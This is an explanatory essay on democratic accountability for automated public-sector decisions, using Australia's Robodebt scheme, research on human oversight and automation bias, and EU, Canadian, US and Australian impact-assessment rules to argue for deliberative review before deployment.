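# Democratic accountability for AI-supported public decisions, and deliberative review before deployment

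## What does democratic accountability mean when an AI system shapes a public decision?

Public agencies use software to help decide who gets a welfare payment, which reports of child neglect a social worker follows up, where police patrol and which patients get priority. An AI decision system is software that recommends or makes decisions about people or public resources, whether it uses fixed rules, a statistical model fitted to past cases, or a language model. The definition is deliberately broad because even simple calculations can do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme used little more than division, and it raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people.

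Such a system can play several roles. An Australian Senate committee lists five in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, its chapter on automated decision-making, and they reduce to three:

- **Informing.** The software gathers facts or produces a score, and an official decides what to do with it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a system of this kind, which, as Santoro (2026) describes in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, combines administrative records into risk scores for the staff who screen child welfare cases.
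- **Recommending.** The software proposes an outcome, such as refusing a claim, and an official accepts or rejects it.
- **Deciding alone.** The outcome takes effect without any official looking at the case.

These are less distinct in practice than on an organisation chart. A caseworker who accepts almost every recommendation has in effect let the software decide, which is one reason case-by-case human checks often fall short.

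### Who answers to whom

People use "accountability" loosely, for openness, good service or decent behaviour in general. Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* proposed a narrower definition that an observer can check for. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor (an official or agency) and a forum (a minister, parliament, court or auditor). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

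Scholars dispute whether the third part belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from providing information at no risk. Besides legal penalties, the consequences can include a forced resignation, bad publicity, or a veto that lets the forum block or amend a decision. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against government, usually cannot punish anyone but can expose a failing and leave parliament to press the minister. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because an agency could publish all its code without any particular body having the job of reading it and asking questions.

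In a parliamentary democracy these relations form a chain. Voters delegate power to elected representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of theirs to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction. If an agency stops a woman's housing benefit, the caseworker answers to a manager, the manager to the head of the agency, the head to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at the next election. Courts, ombudsmen and auditors are outside this chain but can also demand explanations.

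Accountability depends on someone being able to give the reason for a decision. A caseworker who judged the claim herself can usually do that, but one who passed on a computer's result often cannot, because the reason lies in a rule that other people wrote, perhaps at a contractor and perhaps years earlier. This difficulty is older than computers, and Bovens discusses it as the problem of "many hands". So many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, and an organisation's conduct comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Software involves still more people, and it fixes their choices in a form that few of those involved can read.

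### Robodebt

Australian social security law bases each payment on what a person actually earned in a given fortnight. The tax office, however, held figures that employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted to find people who had under-reported their wages, and from 2015 it bridged the gap by averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation by the federal anti-corruption body, sets out the procedure:

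1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax office data.
2. Spread it evenly across the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average is higher, invite the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to show it, demand repayment.

Suppose a man works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight, loses his job, and truthfully reports no earnings during his thirteen fortnights on benefits. His income for the year is $26,000. Averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including the thirteen in which he earned nothing, so he wrongly appears to have concealed $13,000.

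Averaging had been used before in limited circumstances, but it now became the automatic result whenever a person did not supply other evidence. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission (a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence) into the scheme, describes the change in an overview that the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023). Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments and aimed to keep staff out of the process. Officials even deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the pilots. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging. The government stopped the practice in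 November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

Many people could have answered questions about averaging, and several bodies asked them. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, received a misleading explanation of the 2014 advice, and reported that the scheme's rules matched the law. Ministers then cited that report against their critics. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside individual debts because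 averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and carried on with all the others, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

So the forums existed and could ask questions, but accountability failed at the first step because the explanations they received were false or incomplete. A tribunal that judges one debt at a time also has no power over the rule that produced it. The royal commission found that officials had consulted no outside parties with an interest in welfare about how the scheme would affect people. Such people might well have spotted the problem. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who later analysed the scheme's data for the commission, told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

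### What the inquiries found about responsibility

The royal commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis, and it criticised the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies as ineffective. Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services in 2015 and later prime minister, had signed the February briefing, which included a warning about the law. He then took a proposal to Cabinet that contradicted this warning, without asking why it had changed. In the commission's view, he had allowed Cabinet to be misled and had failed in his ministerial responsibility.

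The commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption body first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In 2026 it found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not hear key admissions that witnesses had made to it.

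Its reasoning on Morrison involves two different ideas of responsibility. By constitutional convention, a minister answers to Cabinet and parliament for a department's failures, whether or not the minister is personally to blame. Whether a minister acted corruptly depends on personal honesty. Bovens would call the first idea hierarchical accountability and the second individual accountability. The investigators found that ministers treated a finished proposal as the departments' assurance that they had settled all the issues, and that Morrison, who was not a lawyer, had no particular reason to see that they had not. The two inquiries also differed on some facts. The later one heard evidence that staff had long used averaging as a last resort, which several witnesses before the royal commission said they had known nothing about.

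The outcome is uncomfortable on either view. The Australian Government, by then led by the other party, wrote in its response to the royal commission that former ministers bore "ultimate responsibility". Yet the findings of corrupt conduct were against two public servants, and they came eleven years after Cabinet approved the scheme. Accountability this late may still punish and deter, but it did nothing for the people who had paid under the scheme.

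### Design as a policy choice

When a person did not reply, the software could have closed the file or passed it to an officer. Officials at the Department of Human Services chose to have it raise a debt. That choice moved the burden of proof from the state to the citizen for hundreds of thousands of people, though it looks like a technical setting.

Systems that learn from data contain more choices of this kind. The first is what to predict. A child protection agency wants to know which children will come to harm, but harm often goes unrecorded, so the designers may train the model to predict something that is recorded, such as whether a court later removed the child from home. That model learns what authorities did, including their mistakes.

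Officials must also decide which errors to accept. A fraud model typically gives each applicant a score, and the agency investigates everyone above some threshold, including some honest people (false positives), and misses the fraudsters below it. Suppose a high threshold flags 300 people, of whom 100 have cheated and 200 are honest, while a lower one flags 1,000, of whom 150 have cheated and 850 are honest. Lowering the threshold catches 50 more cheats and puts 650 more honest people under investigation. A statistician can estimate those numbers but has no special authority on whether the trade is acceptable, which depends on how much an investigation hurts an honest person, how much money is at stake and who bears the mistakes. Amsterdam's officials faced such questions when they built an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation.

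Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, separates two kinds of failure. Administrative errors are faults of calibration, data or monitoring. Political errors are failures to decide openly how to weigh, for example, equity against efficiency, or which communities come first. An official who reviews results at the end of the process may catch some administrative errors but will mostly miss political ones, because the system is working as its designers intended. Santoro's main example is a hypothetical city whose software gradually steers investment and police patrols in ways that widen existing gaps. His argument is about adaptive systems that set some of their own intermediate goals, but Robodebt suggests that it also holds for much cruder ones. He proposes that legislatures, city leaders and purchasing departments set limits before a system goes into use. He does not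 propose that ordinary citizens take part, and the reasons for deciding these matters early do not by themselves establish who should decide them.

### Deliberation and deliberative review

Some proposals would have the public deliberate on such choices. In deliberation, participants exchange reasons and evidence and may change their minds before reaching a judgment, whereas an opinion poll collects the views people already hold.

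Because a whole population cannot deliberate together, organisers often convene a mini-public, a small group of citizens usually chosen by lot to mirror the population in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and income. The largest common form is the citizens' assembly. *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes it as 50 to 150 people who learn about the issue from experts and advocates, discuss it in groups with independent facilitators, and then agree on conclusions. A citizens' jury does the same on a smaller scale, traditionally with 12 to 25 members who hear witnesses and answer a set question, although some organisers use the name for much bigger groups.

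A deliberative review is a structured public examination of a proposed AI decision system, or of a major recommendation that such a system has made, before either takes effect. A mini-public, a panel of experts or a committee of elected members might conduct it. The term has no settled use. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, a September 2024 notice from the group Connected by Data, Tim Davies applied "deliberative review" to public input into scientific reports and global summits on AI.

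Bovens's definition makes it difficult to count review before deployment as accountability, because he regards accountability as an account that an actor gives after the fact. He classes advance consultation as participation, which may be valuable but lacks justification, judgment and consequences. A meeting at which an agency presents its plans, listens politely and proceeds as before would be participation in this sense. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) may be open to the same criticism. It recommends that government consult the main welfare advocacy bodies before it changes the social security system, but does not give those bodies any power over the result.

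A review before deployment can come close to accountability if the agency has to explain its design, the reviewers can question it, and their judgment has consequences. Bovens counts a veto as a consequence, and he notes that a parliamentary committee can oblige a minister to justify a negotiating position before leaving for Brussels, and to change it if the committee is not convinced. The consequence could also be weaker than a veto. The Institute for Government notes that the Irish government may reject a citizens' assembly's recommendation but has to say why. A review of this sort would add to the chain of accountability, and the minister would still answer to parliament afterwards.

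Reviewers may examine either a system together with its decision rule or a single large recommendation. Reviewing a system means examining the data, the target, the threshold, and what happens to a person who does not reply. Approval then covers thousands of future cases that nobody has yet seen, so the reviewers have to reason from test results and examples, and their approval becomes outdated if the agency later changes the model or the rule. A single recommendation might be a plan that software has drawn up for rationing intensive-care beds in an epidemic or water in a drought. Reviewers can see who would gain and who would lose under the plan, and they may have only days to respond. Approving the software would not settle whether to adopt the plan, since people who accept a general rule about saving the most lives may still object when they learn that the plan closes the only ward in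 their district.

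## What safeguards do governments rely on now, and how well do they work?

Governments that regulate AI decision systems rely mainly on human oversight and impact assessments, and seldom require a deliberative review. In human oversight, a person checks the system's output in individual cases and can override it. An impact assessment is a written analysis of a system's risks and safeguards, usually by the agency that wants the system. Researchers have tested human oversight in many experiments and a few field trials. They have tested impact assessments much less in these ways, so judging them depends more on who reads them and what those readers can do in response.

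### What the policies ask of the official

Ben Green of the University of Michigan gave the best-known critique of human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 documents, including laws, bills, court rulings and agency guidance, that require human oversight of government algorithms or officially advise on it. Nobody keeps a register of such policies, so the 41 are not a random sample. They can show what governments ask for, but not how often they ask for it.

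Green found three kinds of requirement. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions. Others allow officials to use the system but specify that they may depart from its recommendations. Courts tend to describe risk scores for bail and sentencing this way. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, with conditions such as training, authority to overrule the system and some understanding of how it works.

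Green argues that none of these safeguards works as intended. An agency can satisfy a ban on wholly automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with discretion can reject good recommendations as well as bad ones. The conditions for meaningful oversight have not reliably made people better at noticing a system's mistakes. The first flaw Green identifies is that people cannot do the checking these policies require.

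This leads to the second flaw, which is that a check that does not work still makes a faulty system look acceptable. The agency or vendor can defend the system by pointing to the official who has the last word. When something goes wrong, blame falls on that official, who is often junior and had no part in the design. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green concludes that the main check should be a public review before adoption.

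### Why checking can be harder than deciding

Checking a recommendation is less work than reaching a decision from scratch when the errors are obvious, like a misspelt name. But if a system recommends no visit after a report of child neglect, the official can find out whether this is right only by reading the file and forming her own view, which is the original task. She then also has to decide whether to trust her own view or the system's.

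Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes. The system is right in 95 cases out of 100, an official working alone is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, she would catch four of the system's five errors, but she would also disagree with it in 19 of the cases it got right. She is therefore right in only four of their 23 disagreements. If she overrides the system whenever she disagrees, the agency gets 20 cases wrong instead of five. She does better on average by always deferring to the system, but then she signs off on all five of its errors. She can improve on this only if she has some way to tell which disagreements to trust, such as information that the system lacks.

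She may not learn from experience which ones those are. A judge who sets cash bail never finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as the "selective labels problem", in which the decision determines which outcomes people can observe.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. Effort seems to be a large part of the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced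 over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

People can do worse with a flawed AI assistant than with none. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether dark or light cells predominated, which is easy to see. Some had help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the third experiment, participants with AI support made more errors than those working alone, although a warning about AI mistakes reduced this effect. The participants were not clinicians and the disease was fictitious. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a person with an AI system must do at least as well as a person alone.

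### The circular reasoning in State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the program's developer kept its method secret.

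In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score as one factor among several but must not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It expected judges to use their discretion and disregard a score that did not fit the defendant. It also required reports containing scores to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that studies had questioned whether such tools rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

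Green finds this circular. Courts bring in risk scores because judges are thought to predict reoffending poorly and inconsistently, yet when a defendant objects that the score may be wrong, the answer is that the judge will notice. This assumes, without evidence, that the judge can tell whether the score or their own judgement is failing in a given case. The warnings do not solve the problem, because a judge who has read them knows that scores may be too high for some defendants, but not whether this one is too high, or by how much. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the company still provides only limited documentation of how COMPAS works.

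### What officials do with recommendations in practice

Automation bias does not fully explain how officials use these systems, because in some settings they override them often. Prison staff in Catalonia, however, rarely disagree with RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that staff disagreed with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, though just 18 per cent of the inmates it rated high risk went on to reoffend. This looks like rubber-stamping, but the agreement rate alone does not prove it, because agreeing will usually be correct if the program rates most inmates as low risk and most of them do not reoffend.

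Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that American judges, by contrast, often override the tools. They found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Most of this research covers a few tools in the United States, and the reviewers rate much of it as weak, but it counts against the idea that people simply do what machines recommend.

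The best evidence on judges comes from a trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either release on a signature or cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation from about 70 to about 75 per cent of cases, but did not change the rate of wrong decisions.

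This result only partly supports Green. The recommendation did not help the judge, but the judge did not simply follow it. When the two disagreed, the tool was usually harsher, and on its own it would have produced more false positives, meaning defendants required to post bail who would have stayed out of trouble without that requirement. The judge's discretion therefore protected people from the tool's mistakes, but on this evidence they would have been equally safe if the county had never adopted the tool. The trial covered only one judge.

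Other judges use their discretion less well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, citing Stevenson and Doleac, report that judges in the Virginia data who departed from the tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges appeared to respond to relevant facts such as violence against an adult. Less accurate judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

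*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the result that most weakens Green's first claim, from a randomised trial of 4,681 child protection cases in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. They did not have to consult or follow it. Where the score was available, later hospital admissions of children for injuries were 21 per cent lower, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

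The workers did not achieve this by following the score, as they did not increase investigations of high-scoring children as a group. Their notes suggest that the tool gave them time to think about what had changed in a family instead of looking up its history. Teams with the score also investigated low-risk Black children less often, though Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

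So it is too strong to claim that people cannot use a recommendation well. But these workers had what the official in the arithmetic above lacked: the caller's current allegation, which the score did not include, and colleagues to discuss it with. The tool was also fairly good. The trial measured whether people could get value out of a useful system, and a safeguard has to work when the system is bad. (It also formed part of a research programme co-led by the tool's main developer, which is a reason to want a replication.)

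A European Commission experiment comes closer to testing the safeguard. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the one designed to be fair. A person reviewing one application at a time would struggle to see discrimination, since it often shows up only as a pattern across many cases.

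### Designs that might help

One remedy is to make officials record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it interrupts automatic acceptance. Agudo and colleagues tested the idea with 150 people in Spain, who judged the guilt of defendants in three mock criminal cases. The AI's advice was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. In the third case, 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the advice reached the correct verdict, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the advice first.

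An agency acts on the decision made after the advice, however, and there the difference was smaller. Once the people who had judged first saw the wrong advice and made their final decision, 43 per cent were correct, against 34 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging first also had a drawback. In the two cases where the AI was right, people who had not yet seen its advice were less accurate in their own judgements than those who had.

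A more encouraging result came in September 2026 from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). The study randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to different versions of a classroom exercise, in which they chose a teaching plan and the reason for it in each scenario. When the AI's advice was misleading, the odds of getting both right were 1.9 times as high for those who made their own choice before seeing it, and here the benefit lasted into their final answers. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse than the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real disadvantage.

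Perhaps it mattered that Yan's participants had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, while those in Spain could press a button to confirm. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. The experiments also don't show whether the effect would last in an office where an official handles dozens of cases a day and has seen the system be right for months.

Evidence from professional settings is less favourable. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three different forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. Making a judgement before seeing the recommendation also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites research suggesting that people under time pressure may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the recommendation first. An agency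 that bought a system to clear a backlog would have a reason to stop requiring staff to judge first.

Other measures have had some success. Vicente and Matute found that people copied fewer mistakes when told that an AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time than when told it was right 80 per cent of the time, though the statements are equivalent. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which explanations about fairness made people's joint decisions with an AI fairer. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) wrote that there was no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are. The newer experiments do not provide one, but they suggest that an agency should test its own staff on its own system, including with recommendations it knows to be wrong, before counting their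 review as a safeguard.

Green's second claim, about false reassurance, has been tested less. In one experiment, *Putting a human in the loop*, 66 per cent of participants chose to hand a prediction task to an algorithm rather than to another person. When they could adjust the algorithm's answer, the share who chose it rose by 7 percentage points. They also felt more confident in the results, although their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. This fits Green's claim, but the participants were individuals in an experiment, not agencies buying software. His claim that blame shifts down to junior staff is plausible but rests mostly on cases and argument. Robodebt is a partial counterexample, since its inquiries blamed senior officials and ministers, but the scheme had deliberately removed the junior staff who might have been blamed instead.

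As Santoro argues, even a perfect checker would miss most design faults. An officer who reviewed every Robodebt letter would have found the arithmetic correct, and her job would have required her to apply the averaging rule.

### What the law requires

The oldest of these duties still in wide use comes from Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public agencies.

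Because the article covers only "solely" automated decisions, an agency might avoid it by having a person sign off on them. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in SCHUFA that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Regulators are still working out what counts as a real human contribution. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), offers organisations tools for deciding this, based on research, existing guidelines and the few court decisions available.

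The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many used in welfare, policing and migration. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on AI in medicine, summarises the relevant articles. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or interrupt them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These articles write into law the conditions of "meaningful" oversight that Green doubted. They cover awareness of automation bias but do not require a demonstration that overseers actually catch errors.

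None of this binds agencies yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The list of sensitive uses covers most government decisions about people.

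### Who reads an impact assessment, and who can say no

The same two EU laws require impact assessments. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must assess processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies will have to complete before they first use most high-risk systems. This assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and what the body will do if harm occurs.

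Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, has departments complete a scored questionnaire about a system, its data and the decisions at stake. The total score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. The system may make decisions without human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

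In the United States, the White House budget office set the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. An agency must test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, train its operators and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that fell short, unless their own chief AI officer granted a waiver.

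Australia's assessment tool for federal agencies is less strict. Under its guidance in *Accountability*, agencies "should consider" mechanisms to keep a decision-maker responsible. Its questions cover how the design will respect the limits that legislation places on the decision-maker, whether that person can override the system, and what records of reasoning the agency will keep. The planners of Robodebt should have been asked the question about legislation.

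| Rule | Who writes the assessment | Who reads it | Does the public see it? | Can anyone outside the agency stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | The agency, with advice from its data protection officer | The data protection authority, if the agency finds that high risk remains | The law does not require it | Yes: the authority can ban the processing |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | The agency | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results | A summary in an EU database, with a closed section for policing and migration | No approval needed, but authorities can act against a system that presents a risk |
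| Canada's directive | The department, with expert review from Level II upwards | Expert reviewers and the public | Yes, before launch | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | A reviewer in the same agency who did not work on the system | No, though agencies publish lists of their AI uses | No |
| Australia's tool | The agency | *Accountability* names no outside reader | The same guidance sets no duty to publish | It gives no outside body a veto |

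In every row, the body that wants the system also assesses whether it is safe. This is reasonable in that the body usually knows the system best, but it also lets that body control whether the stronger checks apply. Under the GDPR, an agency must consult the data protection authority in advance only if the agency's own assessment finds that high risk remains after safeguards. An agency that considers its safeguards adequate can go ahead, and the authority may hear of the system only after someone complains.

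Canada's scoring raises a similar difficulty. Each level covers a quarter of the available risk points, and a department that reports enough protective measures has its score reduced by 15 per cent. A system with 55 per cent of the points would drop from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding departments for adding protections is sensible if the protections work. Publishing the departments' answers at least allows outsiders to dispute them.

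These assessments often list human oversight as a safeguard, and Article 27 requires agencies to describe it. If reviewers miss most of a system's errors, both the oversight and the assessment will fail, because an assessment that relies on the reviewers will understate the risk.

The rules also have gaps in coverage. The AI Act does not apply to software that only executes rules written entirely by people, and the American memorandum has a similar exclusion. A scheme that averaged annual income would probably fall outside both, but it would come under Canada's directive, which covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement.

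Writing the risks down would not have been enough to stop Robodebt, because the lawyers' written warning never reached Cabinet. An internal impact assessment could also have failed to reach it. A published assessment would have been harder for Cabinet to miss, and outside critics could have objected before the first letters went out. The royal commission recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

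The people affected have little part in these safeguards. The GDPR requires organisations to seek their views "where appropriate", and under the American memorandum agencies should take account of public feedback where they can. Neither provides for those people to question the agency and get answers before a system is deployed, or for their judgement to count in deciding whether to deploy it. Some American cities require an elected council to vote before the police acquire surveillance technology, but national rules for decisions on welfare or child protection contain no similar requirement.

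## How would a review before deployment work, step by step?

Green's 2022 article proposes moving the main check from the official handling each case to the institution that adopts the system. In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why it should use the system at all, and gives evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. In the second, it publishes this justification, and it cannot use the system until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. Green would require this only when the stakes are high enough, so an agency could presumably still buy mail-sorting software without approval.

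These stages begin once an agency has a particular system in mind. By then it may have paid for a prototype and promised savings to a minister. Green acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, suggesting that the public should ideally help decide which uses of algorithms are worth exploring, but he does not describe how.

### Before anyone builds anything

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) offer a procedure for this earlier stage in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, a set of 132 questions for a public agency to discuss before it commits to a system. They compiled it over eight months with 32 people in the United States: seven agency leaders, seven people who build or analyse AI tools, seven people with frontline experience, and eleven advocates for people who deal with public services.

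Only 18 of the questions are about data and modelling. Another 52 cover the goals of the system, 38 cover law, ethics and social context, and 24 cover who will maintain the system once it is running. Some are direct: What evidence is there that the problem exists, and that technology would help? If the tool did its job perfectly, what new problems would that create elsewhere? How rare is the event it would predict? Others need specialists. Lawyers have to work out which design choices the law has already made, a question that could have exposed the legal problems with Robodebt. Someone who knows the records has to check whether a category has changed its meaning, since "reunification" in a child welfare file may not always have meant going back to a parent.

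An agency would work through the questions in workshops. A facilitator picks a topic, invites people who know about it, and gives them a shorter list of questions (for example, 19 of the 52 about goals), which they can add to. The facilitator notes disagreements and any questions that nobody can answer yet, then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the work still to do, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, opens an online forum for anonymous comments, and tells people what it will do about their concerns. Kawakami and colleagues had planned to require consensus in the workshops, but participants said this was impractical because staff in different roles have different values and goals.

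Discussion at this point can stop a bad idea with little effort. One developer recalled that managers had asked for a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The developer thought they saw it as "this cool thing we could do". The model would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate.

The guidebook provides only limited public review, though. Kawakami and colleagues wrote it for agency staff, so outsiders mostly take part once the agency has a recommendation to defend. Advocates wanted to join the workshops, and one warned that agencies put off consultation until "the tool is already created". When the guidebook came out, nobody had yet tried it in a working agency. Nothing obliges an agency to act on an unwelcome answer either, which is the main reason to follow these discussions with a formal stage.

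### The agency's written case

In Green's proposal, the agency starts with red lines, which are uses that should be off limits however well the software works. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance itself and might consider a more accurate system worse. People disagree about which uses should be off limits. In 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked the European Commission to set red lines for five kinds of AI, including predictive policing and risk assessment in criminal justice. The Commission's draft AI Act banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, but only classed most of the coalition's list as high-risk. An agency can report which existing prohibitions apply to its plan, but it is badly placed to decide what ought to be prohibited, so legislators would do better to decide that for all agencies at once.

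If no red line rules the system out, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs. Software applies rules fixed in advance, which suits decisions such as whether an applicant has reached pension age. It is much less suited to decisions such as whether a child is safe at home, where an official has to weigh conflicting aims in circumstances nobody could have listed beforehand. Green thinks machine learning may be appropriate for pure prediction, but not for decisions that require weighing a prediction against other considerations.

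The agency must also show how trustworthy the system is. Green uses "trustworthy" to mean that the system gives validated and reliable advice, whether or not people trust it. The agency should have tested the system for accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and should be able to measure the outcome without relying on a bad proxy. The source code, training data and development process should be open to inspection. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

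Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a two-by-two table. When a decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy, the software can decide mostly or entirely by itself, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the other two cases, people should decide alone by default, and the agency may use the software only as far as rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions. Green treats the table as a simplification of two sliding scales, so the more discretion a decision needs, the more trustworthy the software has to be.

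Robodebt fails on measurement, because an annual average cannot show what a person earned in a given fortnight. A hasty agency might still have classed it as safe to automate, since working out a debt seems to need little discretion and the software did its division reliably. The table is therefore only as reliable as the answers entered in it, and an understaffed agency has a reason to describe its decisions as more mechanical than they are. Green accepts that there is no objectively correct balance between rules and discretion. Reviewers should feel free to reject the agency's view of how much discretion a decision needs, even if they accept all its statistics.

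### Evidence about staff and software

Unless the software will run on its own, the agency must also show that its staff can work with it. Green proposes two rounds of experiments. Researchers first study how ordinary people use the system in a laboratory or online, which is quick and cheap, to find out where people and the system work poorly together and what might help. They then test the most promising fixes with practitioners, such as the agency's own caseworkers. The agency should go ahead only if these tests suggest that the system will improve decisions and that people can oversee it as the agency expects. None of the policies he reviewed required such tests before deployment.

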